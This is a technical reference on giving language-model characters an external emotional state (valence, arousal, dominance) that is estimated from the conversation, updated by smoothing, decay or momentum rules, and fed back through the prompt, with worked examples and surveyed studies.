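# Steering a language model's emotional tone with an external state fed back through the prompt

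## What an external affect state is and how it reaches the model

A large language model writes a reply by continuing the text it receives. It stores nothing between replies, so the program that runs the chat sends it the conversation so far with every new message. An external affect state is a few numbers that represent an emotional tone, which this program keeps outside the model. The program adjusts the numbers after each message and writes their current values into the next prompt. The model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) do not change. Developers have tried the method in companion chatbots, game characters and simulated towns, mostly to make a character's tone change gradually, so that it stays curt for a few turns after a quarrel and one apology does not restore its full warmth.

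"Affect" here means the emotional tone a text expresses. The method does not depend on whether a model feels anything. Subaharan (2026) gives perhaps the plainest version of the method in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, and says the numbers representing affect are not meant to be psychologically accurate.

### One turn of a conversation

Three components surround the model. An estimator turns the latest text into numbers on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control). An update rule combines that estimate with the numbers already in store. A state prompt, usually a sentence or two, then puts the result in front of the model before it replies. In pseudocode:

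```
state   = (0, 0, 0)        # valence, arousal, dominance; 0 is neutral
history = []

for each user message:
    estimate = estimator(message)
    state    = state + 0.3 * (estimate - state)
    reply    = model(history + message + state_prompt(state))
    history  = history + message + reply
```

Suppose a customer writes, "This is the third time I have asked for my refund. Sort it out today." On scales from −1 to 1, the estimator returns (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25), the values that *ALMA* (Gebhard, 2005) assigned to anger for animated characters. If the stored state is neutral, the update rule moves it 30% of the way towards the estimate, to (−0.15, 0.18, 0.08). The state prompt might then read, "Your mood is slightly tense (valence −0.15, arousal 0.18, dominance 0.08). Let it colour your tone, but do not mention it." The model receives this prompt with the complaint and the earlier conversation,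 and writes its answer.

One message hardly shows the point of storing anything. Here the customer complains again and then, once the refund arrives, sends thanks, for which Gebhard's coordinates for gratitude serve as the estimate:

| Message | Estimate (valence, arousal, dominance) | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Angry complaint | (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) | (−0.15, 0.18, 0.08) |
| Second angry complaint | (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) | (−0.26, 0.30, 0.13) |
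| Thanks | (0.40, 0.20, −0.30) | (−0.06, 0.27, 0.00) |

If the program passed on each estimate directly, valence would jump from −0.51 to 0.40 within one message. The stored valence rises only from −0.26 to −0.06, so the prompt still describes a slightly unpleasant mood when the thanks arrive. The factor 0.3 is arbitrary in this example, and a larger one would make the state follow the conversation more closely.

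The pseudocode simplifies the estimator, which in Subaharan's system scores the user's message and the model's reply together. The state in each prompt therefore reflects the turns before it. This creates a feedback loop in which a sharp reply lowers the valence, and the lower valence goes into the next prompt.

In the example, the estimator scored the customer's words, but the state prompt assigned the result to the agent. Gebhard's scheme for naming moods would label the state after the first complaint "slightly hostile", which most shops would not want their support agent to be. A designer has to choose whether the numbers represent the user's mood or the character's and, if the character's, how an angry message should affect it. The newer design in *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory for AI companions, keeps two separate states. The user's affect guides what the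 reply acknowledges and tries to achieve, and the companion's own state may influence only the reply's style.

### Valence, arousal and dominance

The three scales come from research on buildings and landscapes. The psychologist James Russell recalls in *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (Emotion Researcher, 2016) that he spent Christmas 1970 in Mexico photographing places with different emotional qualities. In 1974 he and Albert Mehrabian published a book proposing that a place's emotional impact has three dimensions: pleasure, arousal and dominance. Many papers abbreviate these as PAD, while others use VAD, with "valence" for pleasure.

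Russell later used only two of the three dimensions, valence and arousal. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges emotion concepts around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. The circle captures a good deal, but it places some very different emotions close together. Gebhard's table lists valence, arousal and dominance as (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) for anger and (−0.64, 0.60, −0.43) for fear, so the two nearly coincide in valence and arousal. They differ in dominance because an angry person typically feels in control of the situation and a frightened one does not. In a chatbot, this difference can affect whether a reply is demanding or timid.

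Mehrabian himself proposed using the scales in software, in *Incorporating Emotions and Personality in Artificial Intelligence Software*. They appeal to programmers because a point in a three-dimensional space can move a short distance, whereas a label such as "angry" can only be replaced by another.

The same space can describe emotions, moods and personality traits, which last for very different lengths of time. An emotion is brief and has a definite cause, such as the refund that did not come. A mood lasts longer and is less tied to events. *Affect Simulation with Primary and Secondary Emotions* (Becker-Asano and Wachsmuth) describes it as a diffuse background state that a person often cannot clearly explain. A personality trait is a lasting tendency. Mehrabian (1996) also measured temperament on the three PAD scales, as the average of a person's emotional states across everyday situations.

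In the customer example, the estimate corresponds to an emotion and the stored state to a mood. A trait usually corresponds to the persona prompt, a fixed description of the character that the developer writes at the start.

### Computer characters with a stored mood

Programs kept numerical moods well before language models could hold a conversation. Gebhard built ALMA at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) for a virtual classroom, where a teacher character and a student character took a human learner through the life and death of a star. Hand-written rules appraised every contribution to the dialogue and produced emotions that each faded over a minute or so. The program averaged the positions of all active emotions in PAD space and used the result to update the character's mood. The mood moved towards the average if it lay between neutral and that point, and further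 from neutral if it was already beyond it. A run of frightening events could therefore take a character from slightly anxious to fully anxious.

If nothing disturbed it, the mood drifted back to a default over as much as twenty minutes. Gebhard computed that default from the character's personality. For example, a fairly extraverted and very conscientious character had a default of (0.38, −0.08, 0.50), or "slightly relaxed". The resulting affect shaped the characters' wording, facial expressions and gestures. According to DFKI's *What is ALMA?*, participants in a later evaluation rated the simulated affect plausible.

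*Simulating the emotion dynamics of a multimodal conversational agent* (Becker, Kopp and Wachsmuth, 2004) describes an emotion system for Max, a virtual human who made small talk with visitors to a computer museum. The system, developed at Bielefeld University, grew into an architecture called WASABI. In *WASABI as a case study*, Becker-Asano and Wachsmuth explain it with two axes, one for emotion and one for mood, each with a simulated weight on a spring. An insult pushes the emotion value below zero, and its spring starts pulling it back. While the value is negative, it lowers the mood, and the more negative it is, the faster the mood falls. The mood's spring is weaker, so the mood stays low after the emotion has passed. The program recalculated both values 25 times a second, converted them into PAD coordinates, and used those to pick named emotions. An insult could not make a cheerful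 Max angry at once, because it had to bring down his good mood first.

Subaharan's update rule is of the same type. It has an optional momentum term, which Subaharan compares to a damped mechanical system, and an inertia coefficient that sets how much of the state's last change carries over to the next turn.

The way the state affects behaviour has changed far more. In Max, code connected the numbers to behaviour, so a given emotion produced a given facial expression. In an LLM agent, the numbers go into a prompt as words or digits, and their effect depends on how the model responds to that text. Using an LLM also saves the developer a great deal of manual work. *Feeling First, Speaking Second* (Buscaroli and Tamburini, 2026) points out that the older rule-based systems needed extensive hand-built appraisal rules and could not handle free conversation without heavy preprocessing.

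### The move to language models

An early LLM version, described in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (Croissant, Frister and colleagues, 2024), stored the state as text instead of numbers. It was built for a short game in which the player breaks up with a character called Chibitea in a café. Before each line of dialogue, the program prompted GPT-3.5 to describe briefly how Chibitea felt and why. It then included that answer and all earlier ones in the prompt for the spoken reply. The same model therefore estimated the emotion and wrote the dialogue, and the state was a growing list of sentences. Buscaroli and Tamburini also store the mood as text, but their model rewrites a single description every turn, for example from "Anxious" to "Terrified".

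Proposals to represent affect as numbers respond to a problem with how LLM agents behave. Subaharan argues that agents lack inertia, because their tone flips abruptly from compassion to cold indifference within one conversation, and that more memory does not fix this, because a record of past events doesn't limit how fast the tone can change. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a town of 25 agents, focuses on what happens between encounters. It uses the term "emotional amnesia" for cases where two agents quarrel, then meet again later and chat as if nothing had happened.

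A model's mood is lost between sessions unless a program stores something from the last session and supplies it again. Subaharan's own data don't support the claim of abrupt mood flips strongly enough for the argument, because the agent without a stored state stayed close to neutral throughout the 25-turn test. Within a single conversation, the model also receives the transcript, which is full of emotion.

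### What the conversation already supplies

A developer can set a model's tone through its weights, its activations, the prompt, or the conversation history. An external affect state reaches the model as prompt text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while generating text. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) contrasts this kind of steering with emotion prompting, which adds a line such as "You are happy today" to the input. The conversation history influences tone whether or not anyone intends it to.

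A system can also use an external estimate of emotion to change a model's weights. *Aura* (2026) infers a user's emotion from webcam images and responds by switching LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to the model. It is not an example of the method described here, which works through the prompt.

The conversation history matters most for judging an affect state, because the model always receives the two together. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained small classifiers to read emotion from the activations of Qwen3 and LLaMA models. On the final layer of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the classifier picked the right one of seven categories about 81% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The emotional tone of the opening text remained detectable for hundreds of tokens (word fragments). These results do not prove that the emotion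 shapes the reply, but there is direct evidence that other kinds of behaviour carry over. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that what a model did earlier in a conversation made similar behaviour more likely later, most strongly for refusals, and that the effect disappeared when the conversation was incoherent.

So an affect state has to add something that the transcript lacks. It could add an update rule that sets how quickly a mood fades, with a number the developer can change. Forty messages may contain the whole quarrel, but they don't include such a rule. The state could also carry a mood between sessions, since three saved numbers can bring it into next week's chat without the old transcript.

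Croissant and colleagues compared a version of their game that gave the model the full conversation log with one that added the stored emotions to it. Thirty players tried every version. The paper reports that the added emotions raised the average rating for natural reactions from 4.89 to 5.71, and for sensitivity to others' feelings from 5.39 to 6.25. This is thin evidence that storing emotions helps, because the version with them scored reliably higher than the plain log on only these two of the questionnaire's twelve items, at p = 0.05 and p = 0.04.

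Fang and colleagues ran a larger test with a numerical state. They replayed long dialogues to a model and asked it a final question, with and without a block of text describing the companion's current mood, then had another model grade the answers. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the full raw history in the prompt, the mood block improved consistency with the persona by about nine percentage points and adherence to the user's preferred style by about six. On Gemini, it lowered the emotional-intelligence score from 4.06 to 3.71 out of 5. When the researchers replaced the raw history with an organised memory of summaries and past episodes, the block produced no detectable gain on any of the five measures they used with Claude. They tentatively suggest that a good memory already contains what the mood block would add. The second model graded only single answers, so the test leaves open whether a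 stored state makes tone change more smoothly over many turns.

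## Estimating emotion from the conversation

### Whose emotion the numbers describe

Suppose the refund still hasn't arrived and the customer writes, "You are useless. A toaster would have sorted this out by now." The customer is clearly angry, but the character's state depends on the rule the designer has chosen:

| Rule for the character's state | Valence, arousal, dominance | Likely tone |
|---|---|---|
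| Copy the user's anger | (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) | Snaps back |
| Take the insult personally | (−0.40, −0.20, −0.50) | Hurt |
| Treat it as a problem to solve | (−0.10, −0.20, 0.30) | Calm concern |

The first two rows use the coordinates for anger and sadness from *Emotional Plants* (Vekić, Salah and Akdag, 2026), a study that gave potted plants sensors and a language model's voice. The third row is made up for this example.

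A program can also score the model's last reply. Vekić and colleagues did this because they wanted the state to reflect how the plant interpreted an event. In the refund chat, a reply such as "I'd be happy to look into it" would score as pleasant no matter what the customer had written. Scoring the message and reply together, as Subaharan does, lets a warm answer cancel out an insult.

Most ready-made estimators don't measure how an insult affects the person who receives it. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) compared models trained on 48 collections of text, labelled for the emotions of the writer, the reader or a person in the text. Readers' emotions were the hardest to predict, with an average F1 score (a measure of correct labelling from 0 to 1) of 0.29, against 0.55 for writers' emotions. On one collection of news headlines, a model trained on the emotions of people in the story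 scored only 49% as high as one trained on readers' reactions. The character in a chat reads the insult, so a model that detects the customer's anger accurately may still misjudge how hurt the character would be.

A state that describes the user can also guide what kind of help to offer. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an emotional-support model called NeMo on conversations with a simulated user. The simulator stores the user's valence and arousal, and a written account of how the user sees the problem and plans to deal with it. Each simulated user has a level of arousal at which they are most open to advice. The simulator gives more weight to guidance near that level and more weight to comfort away from it. For example, if the weight for guidance follows a symmetrical curve that peaks at an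 arousal of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a user at 0.9 might get a weight of 0.13 for guidance and 0.87 for comfort.

Training raised the simulator's score for emotional improvement from 61.1 to 88.9, and its score for progress in thinking about the problem from 56.7 to 69.3. The same simulator supplied the training rewards, so these gains are less impressive than they look. But human judges preferred NeMo to its strongest rival on most criteria. NeMo is a fine-tuned model that receives only the dialogue and needs no estimator.

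### Word lists

The simplest estimator looks words up in a list. VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014 for social-media text, has about 7,500 entries, each with an average human rating from −4 to 4. "Good" has 1.9 and "great" 3.1. A few rules adjust these ratings. If a negation such as "not" appears among the three words before a listed word, VADER multiplies its rating by −0.74. Words such as "very" strengthen a rating, as do capital letters and exclamation marks. VADER then adds everything up to a sum S and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

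```
compound = S / sqrt(S² + 15)
```

VADER has no scales for arousal or dominance. Subaharan uses the compound score as valence and improvises the other two. Arousal is the size of the sentiment score regardless of sign, and dominance is the positive share of the text minus the negative share, both of which VADER also reports. Three complaints come out like this:

| Sentence | S | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
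|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is not good enough." | 1.9 × −0.74 = −1.41 | −0.34 | 0.34 | −0.38 |
| "Nothing about this is good." | 1.90 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| "Great, another three weeks." | 3.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Only the first has the right valence. In the second, "nothing" is four words before "good", just too far away for the rule to apply. The third is sarcastic, which VADER cannot detect, so the most bitter of the three gets the most positive score. The refund request from the previous section ("This is the third time I have asked...") contains no emotional words, so VADER would treat it as neutral.

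More seriously, the improvised scales misplace some emotions. This formula nearly always gives negative text negative dominance, which places an angry message near fear. Arousal can't fall below zero, so sadness and boredom can't be represented as low-energy states. Subaharan mainly analyses valence, which is less affected.

### Trained models

A trained model learns from labelled examples and can take word order and context into account. Some of these models are classifiers, which output probabilities for named emotions. To get coordinates, Vekić and colleagues multiply each probability by a fixed vector for that emotion and add the results. If a classifier rated the toaster insult as 80% anger and 20% disgust, the estimate would be:

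```
0.8 × (−0.51, 0.59, 0.25) + 0.2 × (−0.40, 0.20, 0.10) = (−0.49, 0.51, 0.22)
```

Such an estimator can only blend the emotions it has labels for. The plants' classifier covers six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and only the vector for sadness has negative arousal. Practically no blend is both pleasant and calm, so the estimator can hardly represent a contented plant.

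A regression model predicts valence and arousal directly, without using emotion labels. Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, used one to measure the tone of chatbot replies. Its developers had taken XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual language model, added a layer that outputs the two values, and trained it on 34 datasets in 13 languages.

Regression also seems to carry over better than classification to new kinds of text, which matters because few developers have labelled examples of their own users' chats. In Klinger's tests, valence and arousal models typically kept 86–90% of the performance of a model trained on the target collection. Emotion classifiers kept about 65% on the same kind of text and 53% on a different kind.

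### Asking a language model for numbers

A developer can also give the text to a language model and ask for ratings. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way on sentences that people had rated from 1 to 5 on all three scales. To convert such a rating to a range of −1 to 1, a program would subtract 3 and divide by 2, so a valence of 2 becomes −0.5.

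This method needs no training data, and the prompt can include earlier messages, which can help the model recognise "Great, another three weeks" as sarcasm. Explicit wording still helps a lot. On Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, Inoshita and colleagues found that the models agreed with people best on gratitude, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76, and poorly on approval, at 0.10 to 0.15. People often state gratitude outright, while readers usually have to infer approval from context. The task itself is partly responsible for the low agreement, since all the human annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments.

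### Appraisal

The estimators described so far detect the emotion in a text. Appraisal methods start from an event and work out what it means for someone's goals. If a user calls a companion character useless, and the character wants the user's friendship, the insult is a loss. For a support agent trying to settle a refund, the same insult is mainly a sign that the customer is running out of patience.

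*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) uses appraisal in a simulated crowd. About every three seconds, each agent's prompt describes its personality, goal, surroundings, recent memories, current valence and arousal, and what it can see and hear. The model returns a target valence and arousal, a facial expression, a gesture, a movement and a short private reason. The program then moves the stored state halfway to the target. No rule copies emotion from one agent to another, so panic spreads only if the model treats other people's screaming as relevant.

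Personality made a large difference. When agents faced the same alarmed crowd, a stable agent's average target was (−0.20, 0.37) for valence and arousal, and a neurotic agent's was (−0.60, 0.80). The neurotic agent's target valence was slightly negative even when the crowd was joyful. When Durupinar removed the personality description from the prompt, the differences almost disappeared.

The choice of model mattered as much. In one scenario, 26 agents stood in a line with four panicking agents at one end. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, alarm spread down the line at roughly one metre per second. With GPT-4o mini, none of the other agents panicked in any of twenty runs, because even the four at the end showed signs of alarm only 3% of the time. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed to return usable output in 67% of attempts.

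Durupinar tested whether the appraisals were consistent and pointed in a sensible direction, but there is no correct answer to compare them with, because how hurt a character should be is partly the designer's decision. The prompt also includes the current state, so the model may make its target resemble the old mood before the program smooths it again. Leaving the current state out of the appraisal prompt would let the update rule alone set the pace.

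### How accurate the estimates are

Estimates of expressed emotion can be compared with human ratings. Researchers usually report a correlation, where 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the ratings and 0 means no linear relation. *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) gives results for trained regression on 15 datasets of reviews and of texts about finance, politics and the environment. The other rows in the table come from Inoshita and colleagues.

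| Estimator | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained regression (*LogSigma*), average | 0.84 | 0.55 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The texts differ, so the top row doesn't prove that regression beats prompting. All four prompted models are small or cheap, and a frontier model might do better. The drop from valence to arousal is much more reliable, since it appears with every model here and in each of the 15 datasets. A correlation of 0.34 explains only about 12% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 45% for 0.67.

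Word lists do even worse. In *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which follows emotion through 39 literary texts, a Chinese word list reached 0.26 for valence and 0.25 for arousal. Guessing arousal from how far the story had progressed alone reached 0.47.

Arousal is hard to read from text largely because people express it with their voices. "Fine, do what you want" could be shouted or sighed, but a chat program receives only the words. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) compared predictions from transcripts with predictions from sound, using a measure of agreement that also penalises constant offsets. For arousal, predictions from transcripts scored 0.20 and those from sound scored 0.69. For valence the scores were close, at 0.27 from transcripts and 0.21 from sound. Human raters also disagree more about arousal than about valence, which gives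 a model a less reliable target.

Dominance is hard to estimate because it overlaps so much with valence. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the two across 27 emotions in text. After the analysis removed valence, anger and disgust still had more dominance than fear and nervousness, so text carries a faint separate signal. Fazzi and colleagues left dominance out because of this overlap. Without it, a chatbot can't reliably tell anger from fear. A designer may do better to ask a model which of the two a message expresses and then look up that emotion's coordinates.

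### Biased and noisy estimates

The update rule averages out much of an estimator's random error, but not a consistent bias in one direction. Suppose an estimator gives neutral messages a valence of 0.2 instead of 0. With the previous section's factor of 0.3, the state climbs to 0.17 after five such messages and settles at 0.2, so the character stays a little too cheerful even though the conversation is neutral.

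The estimator's errors on neutral messages matter most. In two large collections of chatbot conversations, Klinger found no expressed emotion in 97–99% of requests for code or information. If an assistant mostly gets such requests, its mood depends largely on the estimator's errors on neutral text.

If the program scores the model's own replies, the feedback loop can enlarge the error. Suppose each reply's score rises by half the value of the state. A scoring bias of 0.2 then settles at 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Vekić and colleagues found that VADER and another word list scored their plants' replies as strongly positive, while a trained classifier gave more balanced results. Language models can instead score too negatively. Three of the four that Inoshita and colleagues tested chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did.

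An error that looks random across many users can be a bias within one conversation. For example, if a customer is habitually sarcastic, a word list will produce errors in the same direction every time.

High correlation doesn't rule out bias, because it ignores constant offsets. In *LitArc-Bench*, model ratings of valence correlated with readers' ratings at 0.73 but were off by an average of 0.71 points in one direction. A low average error can also mislead. Qwen3-8B had the weakest correlations in the table above and the smallest average error, because its ratings bunched near the middle of the scale. An estimator like that would hardly change the mood.

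The obvious remedy is to score a sample of messages that people have rated, including neutral ones, and subtract the average error. Inoshita and colleagues tried a version of this for emotion labels. It moved GPT-5.4-mini's label frequencies 9.5% closer to people's and Llama's 11.3% closer, but moved Qwen3-8B's further away because that model had little consistent bias to remove.

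## Updating the state from turn to turn

The update rule determines how far each message's estimate moves the stored state and how long the effect lasts. In the formulas below, a(t) is the stored state at turn t and â(t) is the estimate from that turn's text. Each rule applies the same formula separately to valence, arousal and dominance, so most of the examples use only valence. The formulas come from the systems named with them, but the derivations and worked sequences are original to this reference.

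### Replacement and smoothing

The simplest rule discards the old state and stores the latest estimate:

```
a(t+1) = â(t)
```

Every mistake by the estimator then goes straight into the next prompt. Smoothing moves the state only part of the way:

```
a(t+1) = a(t) + α(â(t) − a(t))
```

This is the rule in the refund example, with α = 0.3. Each turn keeps a share 1 − α of the old state, so the influence of any one message shrinks by that factor every turn. The number of turns until half of it is left is:

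```
half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α)
```

The table shows a neutral character that receives a run of messages with an estimated valence of −1. The last row is the same as replacement.

| α | Half-life (turns) | After 1 message | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | −0.10 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | −0.30 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

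A designer can also choose the half-life h first and compute α = 1 − 2^(−1/h), which gives 0.13 for five turns. The new state always lies between the old one and the estimate, so smoothing can't push it off the scale. If the estimator's errors are independent from one message to the next, smoothing reduces the typical error in the state to √(α/(2 − α)) of its original size, or 42% at α = 0.3.

With a single α, a character forgives as quickly as it takes offence. Using two values can make it forgive more slowly, for example 0.5 when the estimate is below the state and 0.15 when it is above. But if estimates then alternate evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the state ends up moving between −0.37 and −0.24, so the character stays in a bad mood even though the user is neutral on average.

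In Durupinar's crowd simulation, changing the smoothing factor α from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affected the share of agents who stayed alarmed late in a run. The average was 22% at 0.25, 22% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. That makes sense, because α controls how fast the state approaches a steady target, not where it ends up. Agents reappraised their surroundings about every 3.5 seconds, so even at 0.25 the state would close half the gap to a steady target in under nine seconds of a three-minute run. But single runs varied from 0% to 76%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

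### Decay towards a baseline

Smoothing counts turns. If a user leaves after a quarrel and comes back the next morning, no turns have passed and the character is still angry. Decay by the clock solves this. With a baseline b and a half-life T, the state after a time Δt is:

```
a(t + Δt) = b + (a(t) − b) · 2^(−Δt/T)
```

Fu and colleagues use this rule in their simulated town, with b = 0 for every agent and a half-life of 120 minutes. Their clock advances 20 minutes per step, so each step keeps 89% of the state. The table starts from a valence of −0.60 and also shows the decay towards 0.38, the default valence of the "slightly relaxed" character in ALMA:

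| Time since the quarrel | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20 minutes | −0.53 | −0.49 |
| 1 hour | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| 2 hours | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| 8 hours | −0.04 | 0.32 |

Because all 25 agents share a baseline of zero, they end up in the same mood if left alone for long enough. Personality affects their moods only through the prompts that produce their emotional reactions. A separate baseline for each agent would give an optimist and a grouch different moods to return to.

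The half-life has to suit the length of the interaction. With a half-life of 120 minutes, a one-minute pause in a chat removes about 0.6% of the state, and a night's sleep removes nearly all of it. A companion that should still seem slightly hurt a week later needs a half-life of days. For example, a half-life of three days leaves about 20% of the state after a week.

Decay and smoothing work well together. When a message arrives, the program first decays the state based on how much time has passed, then moves it towards the new estimate.

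### Fast and slow updates

Fu and colleagues update emotion at two speeds. After each exchange in a conversation, the language model returns a small change for each participant, and the program adds it to that agent's state. A larger process of reflection occasionally produces another change. With the decay, this gives three operations:

```
after each exchange:      a ← a + δ
after each reflection:    a ← a + Δ
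every 20 minutes:         a ← a · 2^(−20/120)
```

One of their examples is a chat at a pharmacy counter between Tom, a shopkeeper, and John, a pharmacist. They begin with an order and move on to the coming election for mayor, in which a man Tom dislikes may stand. The fast updates moved their valence as follows:

| Exchange | Tom's change | Tom's valence | John's change | John's valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
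| Start | | 0.22 | | 0.22 |
| 1 | +0.10 | 0.32 | +0.05 | 0.27 |
| 2 | +0.10 | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | +0.15 | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| 4 | +0.15 | 0.72 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

Tom gets happier the longer he complains, while John, who worries about prices, gets gloomier. The system then generates a description for Tom's prompt that attributes his improved mood to bonding with John over a shared dislike.

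The fast rule doesn't pull the state back during a conversation. The conversations can last twelve exchanges, and twelve changes of +0.15 add up to 1.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Smoothing doesn't have this problem, because a long series of mildly pleasant messages can only make the state mildly pleasant. A program that adds changes needs to either limit the state or multiply each outward change by 1 − |a|, so that the steps shrink near the ends of the scale.

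Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events, each from 1 to 10, add up to more than 150. At an average score of 5, that takes about thirty events. The model then writes questions about the agent's current concerns, and the program retrieves about thirty memories for each question. The model draws general conclusions from these memories, and a final prompt combines those conclusions with the personality and the current state to produce Δ.

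An argument can therefore count twice, once when it happens and again when the agent reflects on it hours later. This may imitate brooding reasonably well, but it makes the total effect of one event hard to predict. Decay helps limit the accumulated changes, and when Fu and colleagues switched it off, their agents became less believable.

### Momentum

Subaharan's momentum rule stores a second quantity, u, which is the last change in the state. With μ as the inertia coefficient, the rule is:

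```
u(t+1) = μu(t) + (1 − μ)(â(t) − a(t))
a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)
```

At μ = 0, the second line becomes a(t+1) = â(t), which is replacement. Subaharan's "first-order" condition is also replacement, since it uses the smoothing formula with α = 1. None of the four tested conditions used an α between 0 and 1, so the experiment compares momentum with replacement but not with smoothing.

The two lines can be combined. Since u(t) = a(t) − a(t−1), substitution gives:

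```
a(t+1) = a(t) + μ(a(t) − a(t−1)) + (1 − μ)(â(t) − a(t))
       = 2μa(t) − μa(t−1) + (1 − μ)â(t)
```

To see how the state behaves when the input is constant, suppose its distance from the input changes by a factor r each turn. Then r must satisfy:

```
r² − 2μr + μ = 0
r = μ ± √(μ² − μ)
```

For every μ strictly between 0 and 1, μ² is smaller than μ, so the number under the square root is negative and both roots are complex. The state therefore swings back and forth around the input. Each root has size √(μ² + μ − μ²) = √μ, which is below 1, so the swings gradually die out. One full swing takes 2π / arccos(√μ) turns.

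| μ | Turns per full swing | Turns until the swings halve | Lowest valence if every estimate is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 | 13.6 | 6.2 | −1.48 |
| 0.95 | 27.9 | 27.0 | −1.70 |

So no setting of μ gives inertia without oscillation. At μ = 0.8, a steady stream of insults takes valence to −1.48 by the sixth turn, well outside the scale, and then the mood improves while the insults continue. A single insult can eventually put the character in a good mood. If one estimate of −1 follows a neutral start and every later estimate is 0, valence falls to −0.35 after three updates, crosses zero at the seventh and reaches 0.16 at the tenth.

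The next table shows a quarrel followed by a reconciliation. The estimate is −1 for eight turns and 1 after that. The last column uses smoothing for comparison.

| Update | Estimate | μ = 0 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.95 | Smoothing, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.18 | −0.44 | −0.76 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.48 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| 8 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.35 | −1.19 | −0.94 |
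| 9 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.79 | −1.25 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −1.20 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.56 | −0.79 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.16 | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

After the user turns friendly, the state becomes positive at the first update for μ = 0, the second for μ = 0.8 and the seventh for μ = 0.95. With μ = 0.95, the state gets slightly worse before it recovers. With μ = 0.8, it recovers promptly and then overshoots to more than twice the top of the scale, partly because eight turns is close to half an oscillation and the user's tone changes when the state is already rising.

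The hostile phase in Subaharan's test also lasted eight turns. No run with μ = 0.95 recovered in the remaining twelve turns, although the rule alone would recover in seven updates with these clean inputs. Something else probably added to the delay, such as weak scores for the friendly messages or the influence of the model's own replies.

A program that uses momentum has to clip the state, a, to the range from −1 to 1, and how it does so affects how quickly the state recovers. If it clips a but keeps the old stored movement, u, the state still takes seven updates to turn positive at μ = 0.95, because u keeps pushing it down after it reaches −1. If the program also resets u to the change that actually took place, recovery takes five updates.

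With smoothing at α = 0.3, the state turns positive at the same update as with momentum at μ = 0.8, and it never overshoots. Smoothing also removes much more noise. Momentum reduces the variance of independent errors to (1 + μ)/(1 + 3μ) of its original value, which stays above one half however large μ is. At μ = 0.8, the errors' standard deviation is still 73% of the original, compared with 42% for smoothing at α = 0.3. Smoothing therefore seems the better default for most chatbots.

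Momentum does offer something that smoothing lacks, which is a gradual start. A designer may want the first rude message to have little effect and the third to have a lot. The difficulty with Subaharan's rule is that μ controls two things at once: how much movement carries over and how strongly the estimate pulls. Separating them gives:

```
a(t+1) = a(t) + βu(t) + κ(â(t) − a(t))
```

This version does not oscillate as long as κ is at most (1 − √β)². Subaharan's rule sets β = μ and κ = 1 − μ, so its κ is always above that limit. With β = κ = 0.25, valence falls during the quarrel from 0 to −0.25, −0.50, −0.69 and eventually −0.98. It turns positive at the second friendly update and never overshoots.

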